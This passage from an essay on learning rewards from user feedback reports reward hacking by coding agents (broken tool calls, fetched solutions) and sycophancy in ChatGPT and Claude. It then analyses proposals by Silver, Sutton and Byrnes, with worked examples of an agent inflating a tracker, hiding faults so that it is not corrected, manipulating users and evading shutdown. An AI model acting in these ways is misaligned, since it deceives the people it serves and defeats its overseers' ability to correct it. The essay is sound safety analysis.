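Their own examples only partly support this. Users probably did dislike the broken calls and the needless questions, but that dislike couldn't lower the reward, because the software had discarded the example with the broken calls and the questions left no edit to judge. Jackson and colleagues credit their monitoring with catching the excess questions, but they don't say how the broken calls were discovered. Similarly, Alibaba's Qwen team reviewed what its agent did and caught it fetching ready-made solutions, with no live users involved. Cursor's argument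 also assumes that the reward "truly captures what users want", but a reward that did so couldn't be hacked.

Live use lets engineers monitor more than the reward, including how often the agent edits anything and whether people switch to another tool. A benchmark provides neither measure. But in live use, bug reports come from customers who have already encountered the bugs.

Cursor's claim is most convincing for failures that users can quickly see for themselves. Users now usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect reactions to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will be judging finished work.

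### Engineers as judges

The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that users are the most faithful verifiers of open-ended work, because automated tests check only a small part of what someone wants from a program and the person who set the task knows the rest.

To test the idea, the team analysed records of 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company worked with a coding assistant day to day. It split the sessions into 535,737 rounds, each consisting of one message from the engineer and everything the assistant did in response. Few engineers rate the assistant's work, so a language model labelled each of their messages as approval, rejection or neutral. The model had to cite the words that justified the label and choose neutral when in doubt. It also recorded whether a complaint was fair, since people sometimes criticise an assistant that did exactly what they asked.

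Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers who got what they wanted mostly moved on to the next job, just as ordinary ChatGPT users rarely praise an answer. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about faulty execution and 21.1% were about a misunderstood request.

The team compared three ways of learning from these records. Plain imitation trains the model to reproduce everything the assistant did, whatever the engineer thought of it. Reweighting does the same but gives approved work a weight of 1.2 and rejected work 0.8. The third method, Span-KTO, pushes the model away from rejected work. It adapts KTO, which Williams and colleagues used to train chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so that each stretch of work gets its own verdict. For a stretch S, the software computes

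r(S) = Σ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sum runs over the tokens y in the stretch, π is the probability the model now gives each token, and π_ref is the probability it gave before this training. If the model has become 1% likelier to write each of 100 tokens, r is about 1. Training raises r for approved stretches and lowers it for rejected ones, and the model imitates neutral stretches in the ordinary way.

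Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. It solved 59.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation, and 28.1% on one of the company's internal sets, compared with 14.8%. Reweighting came close only on OctoBench, a test of following instructions, where it scored 67.0% against Span-KTO's 67.4%. On tasks the Span-KTO model couldn't solve, an AI judge rated it 34.5% better on efficiency and 26.5% better on communication, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't measure.

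When the team gave rejected work a weight of zero, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because a session that ends in a complaint still contains many competent steps. A weight of 0.5 gave an even lower score, 35.1%, while 0.8 raised it to 44.4%. Because the results are so erratic, I wouldn't read much into the exact weights.

These results show that a model can learn from engineers' reactions. They are weaker evidence that users are the best judges, because all three methods trained on the same records, none was compared with a method that learned from tests, and the team measured success largely by tests. The model also learned from a fixed set of old conversations, so it had no chance to find behaviour that pleases engineers without helping them, in the way that Composer exploited its own reward. The team expects users' verdicts to hold up fairly well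 because they depend on whether the work was useful. That is reasonable for senior engineers who run the code and have to deal with the consequences.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel or a business idea can't check the answer by running code. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy.

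OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

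A small shift in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the main signal and 0.6 higher on thumbs. If thumbs have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, flattery earns more when

0.6w > 0.3(1 − w)

which means when w is above one third. At a weight of 30% the candid answer still wins, and at 35% it loses.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new version, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good, but none of the checks before release tracked sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI sided with the users and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

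By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem from early usage, internal signals and users' feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Users helped to catch a fault that their own clicks had probably helped to cause. This is most likely because a click rates a single reply, and a flattering reply is pleasant to get, whereas someone who complains about the model is judging its manner over many replies, perhaps including those that other people have shared. Even then, users disagreed about the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) covers users' discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy, and about 9.46% of them raised serious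 concerns, such as that it validated harmful thoughts. One user, writing as a mental health professional, defended the affirming style.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to let problems like sycophancy block a release, even when the trial with users looks good, and to add tests for sycophancy. This gives more weight to expert testers' judgement, which Silver and Sutton would call human prejudgement, and less to feedback from people who had used the product, which is closer to what they call experience. In this case the testers were right. OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and let users choose among several default personalities. Whether either would help depends on how people respond to flattery over time and which personalities they choose.

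### What people think of a chatbot that agrees with them

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on flattery in personal advice, and the version that *Science* published in March 2026 added a third. Cheng and colleagues first measured how common such flattery is in 11 chatbots. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time, even though readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong.

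In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from that forum, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how much the agreeable reply changed average answers on a seven-point scale.

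| Question | Imagined dispute, varied style (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varied source (801 people) | Live chat about a real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was I in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Would I apologise or make amends? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| How good was the reply? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would I come back for more advice? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A system rewarded for the measures in the last two rows would learn to cause the effects in the first two. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less, but its agreement swayed them just as much. Asking people whether the chatbot was objective wouldn't have revealed the sycophancy, because they described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the non-sycophantic one.

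People can recognise flattery when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated the more sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher in sycophancy than the others, which is a very large difference. Thumbs-up ratings don't measure whether users notice flattery. Developers could ask users about it, but the answers would be useful mainly for checking the reward, since many people who notice flattery may still enjoy it.

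The effect that Cheng and colleagues measured might be smaller in ordinary use. Their comparison chatbot disapproved of the user, so part of the difference may come from people disliking being scolded. They say they had no neutral baseline because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody knows who was in the right, so some participants who felt vindicated may have been right. The study also measured how willing participants said they were to apologise, which may not match whether they did.

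### Three weeks with a flatterer

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with the missing baseline by using a second model call to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In their longest experiment, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm.

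People found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew faster over the three weeks than in the neutral group. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people.

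These effects are small, and the last one was an exploratory measure. The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, and it left people's mood no better or worse than the other chatbots did. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with it didn't make them blame the other party more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. This result supports the suspicion that part of what Cheng and colleagues measured came from the disapproving comparison.

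Still, the three-week experiment casts doubt on the idea that long-term satisfaction would correct the reward, because users' satisfaction continued to favour the sycophantic chatbot throughout. The harm appeared in how people felt about their friends, which a chatbot company would see only if it asked about life outside the product. The experiment also comes closest so far to measuring, in real people, the slow influence that simulated conversations were too short to show. The sycophantic chatbot seems to have slightly changed the standard by which its users judged other company.

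Letting users choose may not help much either. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three chatbots, without labels, and say which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, well above the one third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the other participants to say that its advice was the most useful. Still, almost half chose one of the others, and nobody knows how many would pick a personality openly labelled as flattering.

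### Approval ratings in a live product

Laboratory studies can't show whether the same thing happens when people rate their own conversations unprompted. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this in Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them worked. Using software that classifies conversations without showing researchers the text, they searched 1.5 million conversations for ones that could lead users to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or act against their own values.

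Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some examples are still disturbing. Claude told some users that their theories of persecution were "CONFIRMED", and wrote complete romantic messages for others, who seem to have sent them word for word. A few of those users later regretted it, saying the messages weren't really theirs.

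Among conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and on made-up prompts it sometimes preferred the riskier answer. People who click on feedback buttons may not be typical, and some users may sincerely want to be told what to do. But the ratings didn't capture the regrets, which came later, and training on them would reward the conversations that a reviewer would most want to prevent.

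### What the feeds learned first

Social media and video companies faced this problem years before chatbot makers did. Their ranking systems predict what each user will click, share or watch, and put it at the top of the feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether this gives people what they say they want. They compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both. The algorithm showed them more political posts expressing anger and more hostility towards the other side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose to the chronological ones.

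Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 Facebook counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. Its data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or other low-quality material. In 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active on the site as before. The harmful signal had brought the company little benefit, which makes this an easier case than flattery, which does bring users back.

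Other platforms ask people directly. YouTube surveys viewers about videos they have watched and counts the time as well spent only if they give a video four or five stars. Very few viewers answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict how the rest would have answered, and the ranking system uses those predictions. The ranking is therefore subject to the same kind of prediction errors as reward models.

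Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. Angry and hostile posts became less common, but there were signs that the feed would show people more posts from their own side and fewer from the other. Users had asked for fewer posts that upset them, and many of those posts came from people they disagreed with.

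## Can users correct the reward function as the agent learns?

When Composer learned to avoid hard tasks by making broken tool calls, Cursor's engineers changed its reward by hand. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could make such corrections through their feedback while the agent learns. They present this as a sketch and say other approaches may work too, but much of their argument that such agents can be safe depends on it.

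### Two nested searches

In the sketch, the reward function is a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. The user types in a goal, and the network picks signals to suit it, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for "improve my fitness". She occasionally reports how satisfied she is, and training adjusts the network to choose or combine the signals better.

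Let φ stand for the network's adjustable numbers and r_φ for the reward function they produce. Silver and Sutton describe the arrangement as bi-level optimisation, because one search runs inside another:

π_φ = the policy that earns the most total reward under r_φ

φ* = the value of φ that makes F(π_φ) highest

Here F(π_φ) is the feedback that users give to an agent with policy π_φ. For the fitness agent, φ could be the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The inner search looks for a policy using sensor readings, which are collected automatically every day. The outer search looks for φ and can progress only when users give feedback. A small amount of user feedback could therefore guide a large amount of learning from sensor data.

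In a DeepMind podcast in April 2025, Silver gave the example of a health agent that starts with resting heart rate. When the user later says she also cares about her anxiety, the system adds that to the mixture. This works only if a sensor or question measures anxiety, because the outer search can't put weight on a quantity that isn't recorded.

Larger mistakes in the reward function take less human data to correct. Suppose a user rates her coach out of 10 once a week, and her ratings vary by about 2 points for reasons unrelated to the coaching. If her ratings would average 3 under one set of weights and 6 under another, about seven ratings of each are usually enough to tell them apart. If the averages would be 6 and 6.5, it takes about 250 ratings of each, or nearly five years per set. One user's ratings can therefore correct a large mistake within months, but they are too few to fine-tune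 the weights. Pooling ratings from many users is faster, but it finds the weights that suit those users on average.

### One objective or two

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton give another description of the same system, in which users' feedback is the one true reward and r_φ is an "intrinsic" reward that the system builds because it helps to earn the true one. They cite a 2004 paper on intrinsic motivation by Chentanez, Barto and Singh.

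Singh, Lewis and Barto later gave this idea a general form in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They separated fitness, the designer's measure of success, from the reward that the agent learns from. The optimal reward function is the one that leads a particular agent to the highest average fitness across the environments it might face. An agent with unlimited time and computing power could do no better than to use fitness itself as its reward, but a limited agent often learns more from a different reward. They drew on evolution, in which an animal's fitness is its number of descendants. That signal arrives too late for any animal to learn from, so hunger, pain and curiosity guide it from day to day.

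Having two levels helps because a monthly satisfaction rating is too rare for a fitness agent to learn much from, while a sleep reading arrives every morning.

For safety, though, it matters a lot which description is true of the system. If the agent maximises feedback, it gains from anything that raises a rating, including misleading the user, and it can plan months ahead to do this. If a separate process adjusts φ and the agent maximises only r_φ between adjustments, a high rating doesn't directly increase the agent's reward. Ratings then favour deception only through the choice of weights. This pressure is weaker, like that from Kumar and Garrabrant's engineers, who keep adjusting a system until one version passes. Byrnes doubts that the footnote and the bi-level description are equivalent, and they do differ on this point. Silver's podcast remarks, in which the system's overall goal is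 to support human well-being, sound closer to the footnote.

### The case for safety

Silver and Sutton admit that agents which learn from experience will increase some risks, but they also expect benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour is causing concern, dissatisfaction or distress and change it, whereas a fixed system would continue as before.

They also argue that trial and error can often correct a bad reward function gradually. In their version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible, the reward function is changed in response to signs of human concern before paperclip production uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system or neglects long-term well-being. They add that, as with human goals, "there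 is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Silver said much the same on the podcast when the interviewer, Hannah Fry, pointed out that an agent told to minimise resting heart rate could succeed by bringing it to zero. He replied that the user would give feedback that she was starting to feel uncomfortable. He didn't claim to have the answers and said that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

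Two of Silver and Sutton's other concessions make correction harder, because a user has to understand what is wrong and be there to say so. They expect people to have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents work alone for long periods, and they think agents that don't reason in human terms may be harder to interpret.

Some theory supports their hope. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that an incomplete reward can lead to very bad outcomes, also found that letting the designer update the reward over time can lead to better results. In their recommender example, suppose the designer checks the system after the total value has peaked at 20. The two rewarded attributes, revenue and engagement, have reached 6 each, while diversity and well-being have dropped to about 3.7 each, and the total is 19.5. If she now rewards the two neglected attributes until they recover, and keeps switching,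 the total stays between 19.5 and 20, even though each version of the reward would give bad results in the long run if she left it unchanged.

She can do this because she sees all four attributes, the losses are small and reversible when she looks, and the recommender doesn't interfere with the switch.

### Three coaches

If the designer sees only a satisfaction rating instead of all four attributes, the outer search can go wrong even when a good reward function is available. Here are three settings of φ for a fitness coach agent that can change the settings of the user's tracker. The scores, out of 10, are invented.

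| What the weights favour | What the coach learns to do | User's rating | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps above all | Pushes her to overtrain until her knees hurt | 3 | 2 |
| Steps, sleep and heart rate equally | Coaches her honestly | 6 | 6 |
| "Active minutes" from the wrist sensor | Turns up the sensor's sensitivity, so she seems to be improving fast | 8 | 1 |

Suppose the search starts with the first setting. The user complains about her knees and gives a 3, so the search moves to equal weights, where she is better off and gives a 6. This is the correction Silver and Sutton describe, and it works. But the search maximizes her feedback, so it also tries active minutes. She doesn't notice the change to the tracker, is delighted with her progress, and gives an 8, and the search settles there. A less thorough search that stopped after the first improvement would have been better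 for her.

Nobody in this story had to plan a deception. The coach maximised the reward it had, and the outer search compared three numbers.

Time can help, if the truth tends to come out. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that she discovers the inflated count, perhaps on a walk with a friend whose watch shows half as much, and that she would then rate the coach 1. If she gives her rating after n months, the average for the dishonest coach is

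1 + 7 × 0.9ⁿ

This is 7.3 after one month, 6.1 after three and 5.6 after four. Honest coaching gets the higher rating if she waits at least four months. But the outer search then gets only three ratings a year, and the coach has had four months to change her standards. In the three-week experiment with a flattering chatbot, users showed no sign of becoming dissatisfied with it.

### Byrnes's objections

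Byrnes pictures Silver and Sutton's proposal as a small learning system inside the reward function of a large one. The user has two buttons, marked good and bad, and the small system learns from them to set, say, 100 coefficients on inputs such as the user's body mass index, a company's profits and Facebook likes. He admits that the essay is vague and that he may have misread it, but his picture fits what Silver and Sutton wrote.

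His central objection is that there may be no good reward function to find. He considers how a very capable agent could raise the reward in each of their examples. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen her sleep, or threaten to kill her unless she exercises. An agent with five years to improve a Spanish exam result could bribe or threaten the examiner. He calls the range of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every setting of the 100 coefficients leads to something like this, a sophisticated way of choosing between them doesn't help.

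The strength of this argument depends on what the agent can do. Equal weights produced good coaching in the example because the coach had few other ways to improve the readings. If it could order medicines, it could use beta blockers to lower her heart rate and sedatives to lengthen her sleep, and equal weights would no longer be safe. So a setting that is good for a weak agent can be bad for a strong one, and the outer search would have to keep finding new settings as the agent improved. Byrnes is writing about agents that can outplan everyone around them, so his examples don't show that the space contains no good settings for a coach that can only send messages.

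Byrnes argues that if we make the obvious fix and add human feedback to the reward, the agent can force or manipulate the person into giving better feedback. He makes the same objection to rewards that include signals of distress and happiness, because the agent gains by changing how people produce them. In his view, putting a learning system inside the reward function changes how the agent games the reward but doesn't stop it. He invites readers to propose any reward function meant to support human well-being, and says he will explain how to game it. This challenge doesn't prove that no good reward function exists, and he suspects that one does, because some people are both very capable and kind.

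He also expects correction to stop working at some point, however good the options are. Engineers now train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like it, change the reward and try again. Byrnes thinks this is a great approach and will be for a while. But an agent that plans well takes likely obstacles into account, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. If the programmers would change the agent if they saw a certain behaviour, a good enough planner will avoid letting them see it, and if it succeeds, they will see nothing wrong with the agent.

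An agent that plans uses its learned value function to judge a plan before trying it, and receives the reward only afterwards. If the value function is wrong about an unfamiliar plan, the reward usually corrects it for next time. But that correction comes too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function.

### How long does trial and error keep working?

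Both sides agree that correcting the reward function as the agent learns works now, and Cursor's repairs to Composer's reward are a fair example. The two sides disagree about what happens as agents get much better.

In the discussion under Byrnes's post, one commenter argued that gaming would hold back AI's abilities as well as its safety. An AI that does research would be of little use to its makers if it learned to write papers that look good but don't work, so they would have to solve the problem before they could build anything extremely powerful. Byrnes replied with an example in which he gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press its reward button if he can withdraw $1 billion and a year of checks finds no law-breaking or other funny business. He thinks this could make the AI's owner a lot of money without solving the underlying problem, until the AI could seize the button.

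The year of checking serves the same purpose as the fitness coach's four-month wait, and it suits money well because a bank balance is easy to verify. Byrnes says the button wouldn't work for research on AI alignment, where people have often believed bad arguments. Well-being seems harder to verify than money but easier than alignment research. A user can tell whether her knees hurt but may not know whether a chatbot that confides in her has made her friends seem duller.

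Another commenter thought the outcome depends on when patching fails. If it fails before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in something better. If it fails well after that, AI may have had time to help with safety. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can speed up AI research but can't yet do safety research. This division is useful, but someone else replied that it assumes companies learn from their failures, and doubted that they do.

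Sutton's public remarks put less weight on keeping control. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that in reinforcement learning "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward". This defines success for the agent but doesn't specify who should set the reward. At a 2023 event, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. In Shanghai in 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said that people and organisations who benefit from fear of AI are stoking it.

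In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton also asked why people worry about AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes answers that the essay predicts what such AIs will be able to do by reasoning about their algorithms, and that we can reason about their motives in the same way. That seems right, since a general view about fear can't settle whether users can correct a reward function, which depends on the particular design.

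### Harm that can wait, and an agent that doesn't mind

Trial and error also assumes that users can correct the reward before the agent does lasting harm. Sore knees recover when the coach eases off, but a torn tendon may not. A pupil can't get back a year spent drilling exam formats, and exams are so infrequent that the tutor may get only one or two corrections in that time. In the discussion of the reward button, Byrnes suggested an "undo" option that would reverse whatever the agent had learned from a press the user later regretted, but it wouldn't reverse the consequences for the user.

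Even quick, reversible corrections fail if the agent gains by preventing them. Suppose the dishonest coach earns 1.0 a day by its present weights. If it does nothing to hide the inflated count, the user complains on day 10, the weights change, and what it does afterwards would be worth only 0.6 a day by the old weights. For 0.1 a day, it can spread the inflation so evenly that she never complains. Over H days, with the present weights as the standard, it expects

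10 + 0.6(H − 10) if it accepts correction

0.9H if it hides the problem

Hiding earns the agent more reward than being corrected when the horizon H is longer than about 13 days. Over 100 days, hiding yields a reward of 90 and correction yields 64. A horizon long enough to be useful is also long enough to reward hiding, as with slow influence on the user.

The result depends on which weights the agent uses to value the future. If it values whatever number the reward network will produce at the time, it no longer has a reason to defend the old weights, but it has a reason to steer the user towards weights that are easy to satisfy, perhaps by encouraging her to complain about the difficult ones. If designers knew exactly how much the agent loses from a correction, they could instead add that amount, 0.4 a day, to its reward afterwards. It would then expect 100 from accepting the correction and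 still 90 from hiding. But it would also gain nothing from being corrected, so it would have no reason to repair a broken complaints form.

### Feedback as evidence

The other main approach treats feedback as evidence of what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues set it out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and researchers now often call the problems it describes assistance games. A person and an agent act in the same world and share a reward that depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the agent has to infer it from her behaviour, including her choices, instructions and complaints.

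The bi-level proposal maximises the user's rating, while an agent in an assistance game treats the rating as evidence of something else, such as her fitness. If the agent knows that it made the tracker more sensitive, an 8 from a user who trusts the tracker is very weak evidence of her fitness, so the agent gains nothing by inflating the count.

Uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to accept correction. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that a hard training plan would benefit the user by 5 and a 40% chance that it would harm her by 4. If it simply goes ahead, the expected benefit is 1.4. If it asks first, and she says yes only when the plan would benefit her, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 5 = 3.0. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, the benefit of asking falls to

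3 − 4.6e

Asking is still better as long as she is wrong less than about 35% of the time. If the agent learns more and becomes 99% sure that the plan would help, asking is better only if she is wrong less than 0.8% of the time. An agent that is nearly certain therefore has almost no reason to defer to an ordinary, fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this point in a follow-up paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), where the robot's reason to let a person switch it off depends on its own uncertainty and on how reliable her decisions are.

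That is fine if the agent is right, but if it has the wrong idea of how her behaviour reflects her goals, more data can make it confidently wrong. An agent that assumes ratings always show what people want would read the inflated 8 as proof of excellent coaching. The approach moves the difficulty from specifying the reward function to modelling the user, and it needs a detailed model of the kind that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. That may still be an improvement, because an agent with a mistaken assumption about people has at least some reason to ask questions, which an agent with a mistaken reward function lacks.

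### Designing rewards for honesty

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that nearly every reward function in the research literature is what he calls "behaviorist", meaning that it depends only on what an agent does and what happens in the world. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. The coach's user complains only when she notices an inflated count, so her complaints teach the coach to inflate the count less noticeably.

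People's own reward systems seem to work differently. Someone can feel proud or ashamed of an act no one will ever find out about, and Byrnes thinks this is because some of the brain's rewards depend on what a person is thinking. An artificial version would need to read the agent's internal state. The probes that detect a user's age from a chatbot's internal state are a crude start, but they fail badly on conversations unlike their training examples. An agent that loses reward when a probe detects something might also learn to represent it in a form the probe misses.

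Byrnes also sketches an AI that scores each plan on whether there will be lots of paperclips in the end and whether humans will remain in control throughout. He notes that a ranking of final outcomes can't express the second criterion, because an AI could take control now and hand it back later. This is a problem for grounded rewards because they measure outcomes. For example, a sensor reading at the end of the month can't show whether the user was free to change her mind during the month.

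He has no solution to the related problem of when to stop training. If training keeps fitting an agent's desires to its reward function, the agent ends up exploiting every error in the function. If training stops early, the agent's goals depend on what it happened to have learned by then, and it has to extend them to new situations. Silver and Sutton's agents never stop learning, so they would face the danger of exploiting errors, with the outer search as the only safeguard.

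### A reward that software rewrites

*EAU* (environment, agent and user), by Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is the closest recent experiment to the proposal, but it uses a coding agent, Claude Code, in place of users to correct the rewards. While a smaller language model trains by reinforcement learning on tasks that involve questioning a simulated user, the coding agent regularly reads the logs and looks for problems. It can add a reward for a useful intermediate step, revise one that encourages bad habits, change the simulated user's behaviour or adjust the training settings, all without stopping the run. If it finds a serious fault, it can start again, and it keeps notes for later runs.

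Cai and colleagues also describe their problem as bi-level. The outer objective is task success, which is rare but usually checkable, and the inner objective is a frequent but noisy reward for how the conversation goes.

With a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, EAU scored 0.627 overall on two benchmarks, compared with 0.545 for the best earlier method. On one benchmark, ColBench, the score for successful completion rose from 0.439 to 0.600. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0.200, and a coding agent with only a general instruction to improve training reached 0.207, so most of the gain came from Cai and colleagues' tools and procedure. The methods didn't use the same total amount of computing, since EAU could use up to five runs.

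This is good evidence that software can repair a reward function during training, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The system usually had a checkable measure of success to aim for, whereas Silver and Sutton's would aim for user satisfaction. It also couldn't influence the final tests, because Cai and colleagues kept the test tasks and scoring fixed and didn't use the results to guide any changes. The fitness coach had no such separation between training and testing.

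On ColBench, the coding agent abandoned its first three runs after finding severe problems. With simulated users, this wastes only computing time. With real people, each abandoned run would take up part of somebody's training plan or Spanish course. EAU could also improve the training by rewriting the simulated users. That is a sensible way to fix a simulator, but people would not want an agent to change them in the same way. Cai and colleagues warn that good scores in simulation are not evidence of safe or reliable behaviour with real users.
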